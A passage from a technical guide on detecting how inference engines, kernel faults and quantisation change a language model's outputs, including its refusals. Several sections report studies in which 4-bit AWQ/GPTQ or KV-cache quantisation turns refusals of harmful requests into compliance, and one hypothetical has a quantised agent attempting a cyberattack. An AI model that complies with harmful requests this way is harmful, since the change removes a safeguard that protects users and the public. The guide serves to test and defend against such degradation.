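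Most of these switches also change how the program rounds, which can flip a near-tie by itself. If changing almost any switch makes a refusal appear or disappear, the refusal probably depends on a near-tie. If only one switch affects it, and the same switch affects the responses to several other prompts, that switch probably controls the faulty code.

### What the faults look like

It helps to know which faults are common. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, classified 929 bugs from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. About 65% caused a crash. Another 13% caused unexpected output, and 102 of those affected the text of replies:

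| What was wrong with the text | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
| Different output in different settings or programs, with randomness off | 17 |
| Replies far too short, or endless | 15 |
| Repeated strings | 13 |

A person could notice most of these unexpected outputs from a single reply, but the 17 inconsistent cases need a comparison. More than half of the unexpected outputs came from mistakes in how the programs carried out a calculation. For instance, vLLM once had an error in the part of attention that encodes token order.

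Gu and colleagues searched for reports with words such as "accuracy" and "inconsistent", so they found subtler bugs. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was normal-looking text with lower benchmark scores. They sorted the causes into four groups:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The serving program itself, such as its use of CUDA graphs | 30.6% |
| The model's definition or settings, including chat templates | 25.5% |
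| Kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

These shares match 30, 25, 24 and 19 out of 98, so Gu and colleagues seem to have assigned more than one cause to some of the 70 reports.

Both studies depend on bugs that somebody noticed and reported, and neither lists changed refusals as a symptom. A fault that turned a few refusals into answers would cause no crash or garbled text, and a user who got the answer they wanted would have little reason to report it. Such faults could be more common than either study suggests.

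### Comparing values layer by layer

If switching settings doesn't isolate the fault, the tester can give both programs the same tokens, save the output of every component, and look for the first component whose outputs differ. *Mind the Gap* (2025) does this to compare different kinds of chip. It checks the operations in order until the difference between two outputs exceeds a fixed tolerance. This tolerance has the same form as FUEL's but is stricter, allowing a difference of 0.0025 for a number near 20.

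This is too strict for 16-bit models, because neighbouring BF16 numbers of that size are 0.125 apart and a single correct rounding could fail. Rounding errors also build up. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that the expected error grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, at least in a newly initialised model. A tolerance that suits layer 2 may therefore raise false alarms at layer 60.

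TTrace, Jiang and colleagues' tool for checking training programs, sets a separate error threshold for each component. To set these thresholds, it runs the reference twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of one rounding error. The gap between the two runs shows how much the model normally magnifies a harmless error. In the BF16 examples they plotted, ordinary errors were about the size of BF16's rounding step, while bugs produced errors about 100 times as large. TTrace detected all 11 known bugs they tried in NVIDIA's training software and found three new ones. It took 54 seconds to detect one bug, while developers watching the training curve would have needed 6 hours and 40 minutes to see a 3% discrepancy.

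Once one component goes wrong, later ones receive bad input and look wrong too. TTrace can prevent this by overwriting every component's input with the same values in both programs, so that any error in a component's output comes from that component.

A tester can also narrow down the cause without checking every component in turn. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle disputes between a customer and a company that runs a model for them. The method splits the calculation into parts, finds the first part whose output differs too much, and splits that part again. With ten parts at a time, it could narrow 1,000 operations down to one in three rounds. Each operation has its own threshold, based on its normal error measured beforehand on several types of GPU.

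### How Ekka finds the faulty component

For all these comparisons, the tester must know which components of the two programs correspond. Matching them is a large part of the work when one program is transformers and the other is a fast serving program. *Ekka* (2026), a shorter account by Gu, Zhang and colleagues, gives an example of a problem that took developers three months to solve. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to recent ones, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by nearly 30% with no error message. Asked for the total cost of a sandwich order, the model gave the correct answer of $29 in transformers but answered $100 in vLLM.

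Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, uses a language model to do the matching. The tester gives it some prompts and both programs' settings, and specifies which program is the target (the suspect one) and which is the reference. Ekka then lists the three components most likely to be at fault.

Ekka first pairs up components. It reduces each program's version of the model to a short outline in which repeated layers appear once, and the language model matches the two outlines. Names can be misleading because components with the same name can do different things. Both transformers and vLLM have a component called RotaryEmbedding, part of a method that encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key. In transformers it only calculates the sines and cosines, while in vLLM it performs the rotation. Ekka therefore lets the language model look up the code. It also rejects pairs that include nonexistent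 components and requires a reason for every unmatched component.

The next step is to make the outputs comparable. vLLM calculates the queries, keys and values in one component, while transformers uses three. In one example with a prompt of S tokens, the three outputs in transformers have the shapes 1 × S × 1,024, 1 × S × 512 and 1 × S × 512. The language model writes a short Python function that removes the first dimension and joins the three into one array of S × 2,048, the same shape as vLLM's. The language model needs the most help with this step. When it wrote the code in one attempt, it aligned about 7% of components correctly. Automatic checks, tools for comparing arrays and a library of working examples raised this to about 88%.

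Ekka then calculates an error ratio for each pair:

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

X_T and X_R are the target's and the reference's outputs in low precision, such as BF16, and Y_R is the reference's output in full precision, such as FP32. The double bars mean Euclidean distance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio compares the target's distance from the full-precision output with the distance that low precision alone causes in the reference.

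Suppose a component's output contains only two numbers. The table gives their errors, in thousandths, compared with the full-precision reference.

| Program | Errors | Distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference in low precision | 3 and −4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | |
| Correct target | −4 and 4 | √(16 + 16) ≈ 5.7 | 5.7 / 5 ≈ 1.1 |
| Faulty target | 12 and 16 | √(144 + 256) = 20 | 20 / 5 = 4 |

The correct target and the low-precision reference differ by 10.6, about twice as much as either differs from the full-precision answer, because their errors are in opposite directions. Comparing these two low-precision programs directly would therefore overstate the correct target's error.

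Ekka checks the components in the order they run for the first one where the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high. It discounts a single spike, which usually means the alignment code was wrong.

To check the threshold, Gu and colleagues measured correct components in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on different pairs of programs. The median ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and the 99th percentile never exceeded 1.41. They also measured the faulty component in nine real bugs. The lowest ratio was 3.13, for an attention window of the wrong size, and the other eight ranged from 9.47 to 1,093.75.

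On 17 known bugs, Ekka's list of three components included the right one on 80% of first tries. Within five tries, it did so for 88% of the bugs. Each diagnosis cost about $30 in language-model fees. Gu and colleagues also gave nine of the bugs to two general coding agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On those nine, Ekka scored 84% on the first try, compared with 60% for Mini-SWE-Agent and 48% for OpenCode. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 67%, 31% and 27%. Ekka's lead over Mini-SWE-Agent was larger with the weaker model, so a stronger model may well reduce it.

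Ekka also diagnosed four bugs that were still open, and developers confirmed all of them. In one, vLLM left out Gemma 3's start-of-text token, the opposite of the mistake that Pape and colleagues found in Ollama and LMDeploy. Another was the FlashInfer bug with Qwen 2. Gu and colleagues also include it among the 17, so only three of the four are additional evidence.

### Where Ekka can go wrong

Ekka assumes that the reference is correct. Suppose the reference has a bug that moves its output by 20 thousandths in both low and full precision. The bug cancels out in the denominator, which stays at 5 thousandths, but a correct target is about 20 thousandths away from the full-precision reference. The ratio is about 4, and Ekka wrongly reports a bug in the target. If the target's developers copied the bug, the ratio stays near 1 and Ekka misses it. The model developer's original code is again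 the best check, if available.

Gu and colleagues tested the threshold on the same nine bugs they used to show that correct and faulty components have very different ratios. The first-try score hardly changed when they raised the threshold from 1.5 to 2.5. But these bugs were all bad enough for someone to report. A milder bug might give a ratio of 1.3, which Ekka would not flag, and still flip a refusal that had only a small margin.

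The 80% figure also comes from bugs that are fairly easy to reproduce. Of the 70 reports, 36 involved the model's definition or kernels, the kinds of fault Ekka is designed to find. Gu and colleagues used 12 of these and added five newer bugs. They left out the other 24, including nine in models too large for their hardware and seven that needed particular chips. The sample is also small. The 88% figure represents 15 of 17 bugs, with a 95% interval from 64% to 99%.

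Requiring the ratio to stay high could miss some faults. Jiang and colleagues plotted the error from a bug in a model's embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token. The error was large in the first few layers and shrank in later ones. Even if a bug's error doesn't shrink, the ratio can fall close to 1 as rounding error grows. If a bug adds 20 where ordinary rounding adds 5, and the two are unrelated, the ratio is √(20² + 5²) / 5, or about 4.1. If rounding has grown to 40 by a later layer and the bug still adds 20, the ratio there is √(20² + 40²) / 40, or about 1.1. Ekka might misclassify the early rise as an alignment mistake. If so, overwriting the inputs, as TTrace does, would be a better test.

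Ekka mostly cannot trace concurrency faults because it needs a difference that repeats. Gu and colleagues say it is less suitable for these faults, for mistakes in how the program manages requests, and for damaged hardware. This excludes many of the bugs that GRIEF found. Liu and colleagues counted 39 concurrency bugs in their sample. In one, several llama.cpp workers shared a variable used for choosing tokens, so they could interfere with one another.

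For faults like these, testers have to rely on long runs under heavy load. A vLLM developer, slippersss (2026), in *[Bugfix] Fix memory inconsistency in cross-process shared memory*, reports testing a fix on four servers for six days with up to 576 simultaneous requests. The problem didn't return, although it might have appeared several times in a similar test before the fix. If the unfixed system averaged three failures per test of this length, it would still get through one without a failure about 5% of the time (e⁻³), so the result is good evidence that the fix worked, but not proof.

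### When rounding itself is the fault

Gu and colleagues classify 19.4% of causes as precision alone, with no logical defect. These cases are the hardest to label as either faults or permitted rounding. If a program adds 1,000 ones in BF16, one at a time, the total stops increasing at 256. Each addition follows the format's rules, but the final total is 744 too low. An FP16 total has the same problem at 2,048.

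One of the 17 bugs was of this kind. vLLM kept a running total in BF16, and an embedding model used for search gave different results in vLLM than in transformers. The developers treated this as a bug, which seems right even though it is hard to prove that vLLM broke a rule. A user who picks BF16 accepts its unavoidable errors but has no reason to accept much larger ones.

The error ratio makes this distinction measurable, because the reference also runs in low precision. A ratio near 1 means that the target loses about as much accuracy as the reference does in the same format. In another of the bugs, vLLM used the wrong number format for ERNIE 4.5's gate, the component that chooses which parts of the model process each token. The error ratio was 9.47, so most of the error was avoidable. If two programs both have ratios near 1 but only one produces a refusal, there may be nothing to fix in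 either.

Another way to separate rounding errors from faults is to calculate the largest error that rounding could cause. Yao and colleagues do this for each operation, and an error above the limit can't come from rounding alone. But the errors they measured in transformer models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the limit, so an error 50 times the usual size could pass. They also simulated attackers who secretly altered a model's calculations. The attackers succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3 8B when they had to stay only within the theoretical limits, but never when they had to stay within thresholds based on measured errors. Measured thresholds are therefore better for finding faults, though exceeding one is weaker proof of a fault than exceeding the theoretical limit. All these tests used FP32, so the figures could differ for 16-bit models.

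The 19.4% is inexact because some reports seem to have more than one cause, so some of the 19 precision cases may also include a logical defect. If each of the 19 comes from a different report, precision played a part in 27% of the 70 reports.

### Anthropic's three bugs

The last step in testing a diagnosis is to try a fix. The tester replaces only the suspected component, reruns both the original and shortened prompts, and checks that the number of flips across the whole prompt set falls to the noise floor. If the difference disappears on one prompt but the flip count hardly changes, the replacement has probably only shifted a near-tie. A fix can also remove a symptom without removing its cause, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered in 2025.

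Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why some of Claude's replies got worse that August and September. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and three bugs overlapped:

| Bug | Began | Effect | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long ones | August 5 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour | September 4 |
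| TPU servers had a wrong setting | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and syntax errors in code | September 2 |
| A compiler fault corrupted the list of likely tokens | August 25 or 26 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, and suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 |

The third bug dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, when they should always choose it. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a precision mismatch. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time, so the most likely token could differ between two steps. For example, suppose one step finds a highest probability of 0.7010 in FP32, and the next keeps only tokens that reach this value. If the second step holds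 the same probability in BF16, the value rounds to 0.6992 and the step discards the most likely token.

The compiler was working as designed, because a setting that is on by default allows it to use extra precision. In late August, the engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch. They believed they had dealt with the root cause, so they also removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault.

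This fault was in approximate top-k, a fast way to find the k most likely tokens. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* describes one such method, which divides the list into chunks, takes the largest number from each, and sorts only those. It can miss the second-largest number if the largest is in the same chunk, but it never misses the largest. Anthropic likewise expected its version to be inaccurate only for the least likely tokens, so losing the most likely one was a fault rather than an expected approximation error. It happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could change depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

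The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the fault and sent it to the compiler's developers. The program gave the right answer on CPUs, which suggested that the fault was in the TPU version of the operation rather than in the program's logic. This also shows why a tester should run the comparison on the same kind of chip that serves users. Willison (2025) observed that the code in the postmortem uses JAX, Google's numerical library, and the JAX source code (2021) may explain the CPU result. JAX's approximate top-k function is optimised only for TPUs, and on other chips it sorts the list. If Anthropic used this function, the CPU run never ran the faulty routine.

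Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which no longer caused the severe slowdown it once had, and moved some other operations to FP32. It rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as well, although its engineers had not been able to reproduce the fault there.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks and safety evaluations, but it says that the evaluations it ran "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". It attributes this partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes and partly to noise in the evaluations. Averaging can also hide a rare fault. If a bug affects 0.8% of requests and cuts the score on those from 80% to 40%, the overall score falls by 0.32 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points on 1,000 questions.

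Engineers at first had little other evidence. Privacy rules limited their access to users' conversations, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an early notice that attributed 56.5 hours of worse replies from Opus 4.1 to an update to the serving software. The routing bug had started 20 days before that period.

A direct test of the faulty step would have been far more sensitive than a benchmark. The token with the highest logit must be on the list of likely tokens. A tester can check this for millions of tokens, and a single failure proves something is wrong. The check has to cover the batch sizes the server uses, since this fault appeared only at some of them. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that are better at telling working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks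 continuously on its production systems. Checks on production systems could also catch a routing mistake, which a test sent straight to one server would miss.

Similar complaints in 2026 had a different cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced them to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, highlights one of these. The tool was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept doing so on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. A layer-by-layer comparison on the tokens the model received would have found nothing wrong, because the tool had sent the wrong tokens.

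## When the difference is deliberate: quantised models

Unlike the Anthropic engineers who changed Claude's replies by accident, an operator who quantises a model changes it on purpose. Quantisation stores most of the weights at lower precision, so the logits will differ from the original's even if every kernel is perfect. The tester therefore needs to know how much the model's behaviour changed, and whether the format explains all of the change. Blagojevich and Sunderland describe the decisions that quantisation changes as a drawback to weigh and those that a restart changes as a defect to fix, and they never add the two together.

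Quantisation can still be worthwhile. Clef, the larger of the two decision models, shrank from 54.1 to 16.6 gigabytes in the 4-bit Q4_K_M format. That is slightly smaller than Clef-flash at 16 bits, and the quantised Clef was about 1.5 points more accurate than Clef-flash. Quantisation changed 3.2% of Clef's decisions, whereas switching to Clef-flash to save memory would change 13.3%.

### Rounding one weight

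A simple quantiser stores each weight as a small whole number and keeps one scale for a whole group of weights. To recover a weight, the program multiplies the whole number by the scale. With 8 bits (the INT8 format), the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, and with 4 bits they might run from −7 to 7. Suppose that the largest weight in a group is 0.07, and that the quantiser has to store another weight of 0.0234:

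| Step | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.07 / 127 ≈ 0.00055 | 0.07 / 7 = 0.01 |
| Weight divided by scale | 42.45 | 2.34 |
| Stored number | 42 | 2 |
| Recovered weight | 0.02315 | 0.02 |
| Error | 0.00025 (1%) | 0.0034 (15%) |

The largest weight sets the scale, so one unusually large weight makes all the others in its group less precise. Quantisation methods differ mainly in how they limit such errors. AWQ protects the weights that most influence the model's activations (the values that pass between layers). GPTQ rounds weights in turn, adjusting those not yet rounded to compensate for earlier errors. FP8 and NVFP4 store weights as low-bit floating-point numbers, whose possible values are closer together near zero. A "4-bit" model usually keeps some parts at higher precision. For example, Blagojevich and Sunderland left several components of theirs in BF16.

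### Why scores hide changed answers

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the practice of counting flips in compressed models. They compared six quantisation schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven standard benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but every scheme except an 8-bit version of GPTQ changed many answers, up to 13.6%. They counted only changes from right to wrong or wrong to right. Counting changes between wrong answers as well would have raised the multiple-choice figures by a further 20% to 40%.

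The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change should spoil a right answer more easily than it corrects a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the top two options, which tends to be smaller when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If a model with these rates began with 600 right answers out of 1,000, about 30 of those would become wrong and 53 wrong answers would change. If 26 of the 53 became right, the score would fall by only 0.4 points, although 83 answers had changed.

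Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, relate the margin after quantisation, m′, to the margin before it, m. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives their formula as:

m′ ≈ c × m + b

The constant c is usually below one, so quantisation usually makes the model less decisive. According to Blagojevich and Sunderland, the fitted formula predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 percentage point.

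Shrinking a margin doesn't flip an answer on its own. If c is 0.8 and b is zero, a margin of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and the same option still wins. An answer flips only if b is negative enough or its margin falls far enough below the line. Suppose c is 0.8, b is −0.1, and individual margins vary around the line with a standard deviation of 0.5. An original margin of 4 becomes about 3.1, so that answer almost certainly won't flip. An original margin of 1 becomes about 0.7 and, if the variation is normally distributed, has about an 8% chance of falling below zero. Without the shrinkage and shift, the same variation would give a chance of about 2%.

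An error of 1.0 percentage point is small compared with the 5.7% of decisions that NVFP4 changed on Clef, but it is about as large as the whole effect of the 8-bit Q8_0 format. So the formula is useful for estimating the effect of coarse quantisation, but it can't replace a direct count when flips are rare.

Margins don't always shrink in proportion to their size. *Sirius-Tiamat* tested the formula on a model that makes decisions in a single pass without writing text, and found values of c between 0.95 and 1.01. Margins instead fell by a roughly constant amount, about 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits. The formula still predicted the flip rate on new questions to within 1.3 points. But at 3 bits it explained only 39% of the variation in individual margins, so it predicted how many answers would change much better than which ones.

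Small margins still best predict where flips will occur. Clef-flash gave its top option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of questions. These questions accounted for 86% of NVFP4's flips and all of Q8_0's. NVFP4 changed only 11 of the 18,125 answers to which Clef-flash gave a probability of at least 90%.

Flips may not be concentrated at small margins when quantisation damages a model badly. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) used several tools to convert image-recognition networks to INT8. Flips were concentrated at small margins only in networks that kept their accuracy; in two that lost accuracy, confident answers flipped too. If a quantised language model starts to answer requests that the original refused with large margins, the tester should suspect a bad conversion or a faulty kernel before ordinary rounding.

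### Refusals at 8 and 4 bits

An early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan et al., 2024), found little harm until quantisation became extreme. The researchers compressed three 13-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna) and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including privacy, toxicity and ethics. The 8-bit versions scored almost the same as the originals, and the 4-bit versions also held up well, with occasional improvements in ethics and fairness. At 3 bits, several scores fell sharply, but a test of general knowledge did not reveal the problem.

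Some recent results are just as reassuring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these figures for a new language model on its developer's own safety tests:

| Test | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

The second row also gives the rate of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), which was 18.5% in BF16, 18.4% in FP8 and 17.9% in NVFP4. These similar rates make a large shift towards refusal or compliance unlikely in these tests, although flips in opposite directions could cancel out.

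*Compressed but Compromised?*, presented at NeurIPS, found that moderate quantisation, down to 4 bits, made models more resistant to jailbreaks. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more cautious, because a jailbreak can depend on exact wording or complicated instructions, which a quantised model may follow less well.

The most alarming figures come from Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, though the same study also found formats that did little harm. It covers six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, and measures refusals with harmful requests from AdvBench. A language model judged the replies:

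| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions lost 12 to 68 points on the study's main measure of refusal while the quality of their text stayed stable or improved. Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while a standard measure of text quality rose by more than 8 points. The losses were smaller for Llama 3.2 3B (21 to 23 points) and Mistral 7B (12 to 16). A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. All ten versions that Kadadekar had singled out as dangerous remained so under the new labels, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the result.

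The number of bits doesn't explain the gap either, because Q4_K_M is also a 4-bit format. The gap is surprising because *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that different methods mostly had trouble with the same texts. The paper compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the errors of different methods had an average correlation of 0.82. But these were ordinary web texts, and refusals in a 1-billion-parameter model could behave differently. AWQ and GPTQ files also usually run on different programs and kernels from files like Q4_K_M, so part of the loss may come from the serving stack.

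Other studies found smaller losses. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on harmful medical requests. Qwen2.5 7B had the largest drop at 4 bits, from 37.3% of requests refused in FP16 to 30.7% in INT4, even though its accuracy on medical questions held up best. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10.2% to 74.9% in FP16. The paper infers that INT4 made Qwen2.5 comply with about one in six of the requests it had refused. That figure is the net loss, so the true share is higher if INT4 also made the model refuse requests it had complied with in FP16.

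### Flips behind a steady refusal rate

The difference between net changes and flips is especially clear in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026). This study quantised the key-value cache, which an operator can do without touching the file of weights. It sent 320 harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection to six models, five of which are shown here:

| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits (%) | Refusal rate at 4 bits (%) | Refusals that became compliance at 8 bits (%) | Refusals that became compliance at 4 bits (%) |
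|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.8 | 73.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 65.0 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9 | 49.7 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5 | 38.4 | 10.0 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6 | 33.4 | 6.1 | 20.2 |

Mistral 7B refused 114 of the 320 prompts at 16 bits. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with about 23 of those, yet its total refusals fell by only seven, so about 16 other prompts must have changed from compliance to refusal. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.34 for a split of 23 to 16, which is little evidence of a net shift towards compliance. But 39 decisions changed, about 12% of the total, which is far more than a tester would expect from the control runs on Clef and Clef-flash. Gemma's refusal rate was similarly steady, but hardly any of its decisions changed. The collapse in the title occurs mostly at lower precision. With a 2-bit cache, between 50% and 96%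 of refusals became compliance.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found the same kind of cancellation across 50 quantised models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same, and 4-bit versions changed four to six times as much as 8-bit ones. The conference version, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, reports that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

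A tester therefore can't predict a model's refusals from the number of bits. An 8-bit version will often behave much like the original, and a 4-bit version may too. But the exceptions are large enough that the tester should run the safety prompts on the exact file, cache format and program that users will get. Ordinary prompts can also miss differences that tailored prompts expose. PrecisionDiff found tailored prompts that made INT16 and INT8 copies of a model respond differently on nearly every request it tried.

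### Separating the format from the kernel

If a quantised model stops refusing some requests that the original refused, the tester has to find out whether the format or a faulty kernel is responsible. The tester can build a simulated quantised reference by multiplying the stored whole numbers by their scales and saving the results as ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit weights. This reference has all the rounding errors of the 4-bit file but runs on an ordinary kernel instead of the 4-bit one. If the format also rounds the activations, the simulation has to round them the same way.

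Suppose that control runs flip about 3 prompts in 1,000. The two possible causes would then give very different results:

| Comparison | Flips if the format is responsible | Flips if the kernel is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original and simulated version | 40 | 5 |
| Simulated version and real quantised version | 4 | 38 |

The tester should run all three versions on the same program, because the effects of changing the program and changing the format don't simply add together. Clef-flash in FP8 differed from the BF16 version on 51 decisions when both ran on vLLM, but on only 47 when the BF16 version ran on transformers instead.

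*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* used a similar check. Returning all quantised operations to floating point reversed between 95.7% and 99.5% of the flips, depending on the network. No single type of operation accounted for more than 61%, which suggests the damage was spread through the network rather than caused by one broken operation.

A simulated reference can't reveal a mistake in the file itself. When llama.cpp's converter failed to reorder the rows of NVFP4 weights, a simulation based on that file would have produced the same gibberish. So the tester should also compare the recovered weights with the originals. With simple rounding, each recovered weight should be within half a step of its original, or 0.005 in the 4-bit example above. Weights quantised with GPTQ can differ by more without being faulty, because GPTQ adjusts them deliberately.

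The other approach is to run the same quantised file with a second kernel. *Spec Sheets Are Not Kernels* (2026) explains that, on NVIDIA chips, vLLM tries three INT8 kernels in order (CUTLASS, Triton and Humming), and that a tester can exclude one by naming it in an environment variable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a GPTQ version of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with the Marlin kernel but not with exllama, which ruled out the format as the cause. The researchers traced the problem to exllama, whose cores add their results in whatever order they finish, which kernels for language models normally avoid.

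### Two correct kernels for one INT8 file

A second kernel is less useful if the tester compares only replies. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) ran an INT8 version of Qwen3 1.7B on vLLM with the CUTLASS kernel and then the Triton kernel, changing nothing else. Each kernel repeated its own output bit for bit after two restarts. But the two kernels gave different replies to every prompt in three tests, the largest of which had 64 prompts.

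This could happen without a bug in either kernel. In this INT8 format, a kernel multiplies integer activations by integer weights and adds up the products. No product exceeds 16,256 and the longest sum has 12,288 products, so the total stays below 200 million, within the 32-bit integer limit of about 2.1 billion. The sum is therefore exact regardless of the order in which the products are added. Chen calls this the "integer alibi", because it rules out the addition as the cause.

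The kernel must then multiply the total by two scales, one for the activations and one for the weights, and this is where rounding comes in. Suppose that the total is 62, both scales are 0.12, and the kernel rounds every result to two significant digits:

(62 × 0.12) × 0.12 = 7.4 × 0.12 = 0.89

62 × (0.12 × 0.12) = 62 × 0.014 = 0.87

Both orders are reasonable, and the exact answer is 0.8928. When Chen gave the two kernels identical inputs from every linear layer of the 1.7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, their outputs never differed by more than one BF16 step. These differences still changed every reply, mostly by changing tokens that had only a small lead over the runner-up.

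Chen then rounded the weight scales to powers of two, such as 0.125. Multiplying a binary floating-point number by a power of two normally changes only its exponent, so it causes no rounding. The two kernels now matched exactly on all 448 layers, and whole replies matched in tests of 8 and 16 prompts.

With power-of-two scales, two INT8 kernels should agree to the last bit, so the tester doesn't need to choose a tolerance, and any difference in normal conditions suggests a fault. But this test could miss a kernel that stores its scales with too few bits, because even a coarse format can hold a power of two exactly. The tester should also check that the kernels stay within one BF16 step of each other with the real scales. Both kernels could still share a mistake, so it is also useful to compare them with a slow calculation in exact integer arithmetic.

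The exact test doesn't work for FP8, whose sums are rounded at every step. Chen found that differences between FP8 kernels became larger and more common as the sums got longer, while those between INT8 kernels affected only a few outputs in a million. For FP8, the tester has to use measured thresholds instead, and can check whether they are strict enough by adding known faults. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026), a follow-up to Chen's work, does this with nine families of kernel fault.

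### Quantised agents

Quantisation can also make a model more sensitive to harmless changes elsewhere in the stack. In Patodiya's agent tests (*Same Request, Different Answer*), reusing the cache made episodes diverge more than twice as often with 4-bit weights (Q4_K_M) as with 16-bit weights.

Smaller margins explain little of this increase. From 16 bits to 3 bits, near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common, but the effect of cache reuse on the margin grew by a factor of 4.9. Patodiya then served the 4-bit weights through 16-bit kernels, much like a simulated reference, and divergence was no longer detectably different from the 16-bit level. The extra sensitivity therefore came mainly from how llama.cpp ran the quantised model, not from the rounded weights. This may be because kernels for quantised weights often also round the activations, so a tiny difference can push a value to the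 next 8-bit step.

Cache-off runs repeated exactly at every precision, so this doesn't make the quantised kernel faulty. But it does mean a noise floor measured on the 16-bit model can be much too low for the 4-bit one. If a 4-bit agent attempts a cyberattack that the 16-bit agent refused, the tester should repeat the task on the 4-bit version with the cache on and off before attributing the difference to the weights.

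## Testing a hosted service whose internals are hidden

A tester who runs both stacks can restart a server, swap a kernel or compare the outputs of every layer. None of this is possible when the second stack is a company's service, which returns only text and sometimes the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens. The tester can't see which other requests share a batch or what the company adds to the prompt, and the company can change its settings without notice. Most of the settings a tester should record are therefore unknown.

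*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compares companies that serve the same open-weight models. For the same model and task, prices differed between companies by a factor of up to 8.8, and accuracy on the harder tasks differed by tens of percentage points. A higher price didn't predict better accuracy.

Hosted services also tend to vary a lot in their replies to identical requests. Across 4,104 experiments at temperature zero with fixed seeds, *Same Prompt, Different Answer* found that hosted models reproduced their own output only 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for local models. Testers therefore compare sets of replies instead of single ones.

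### Comparing two sets of replies

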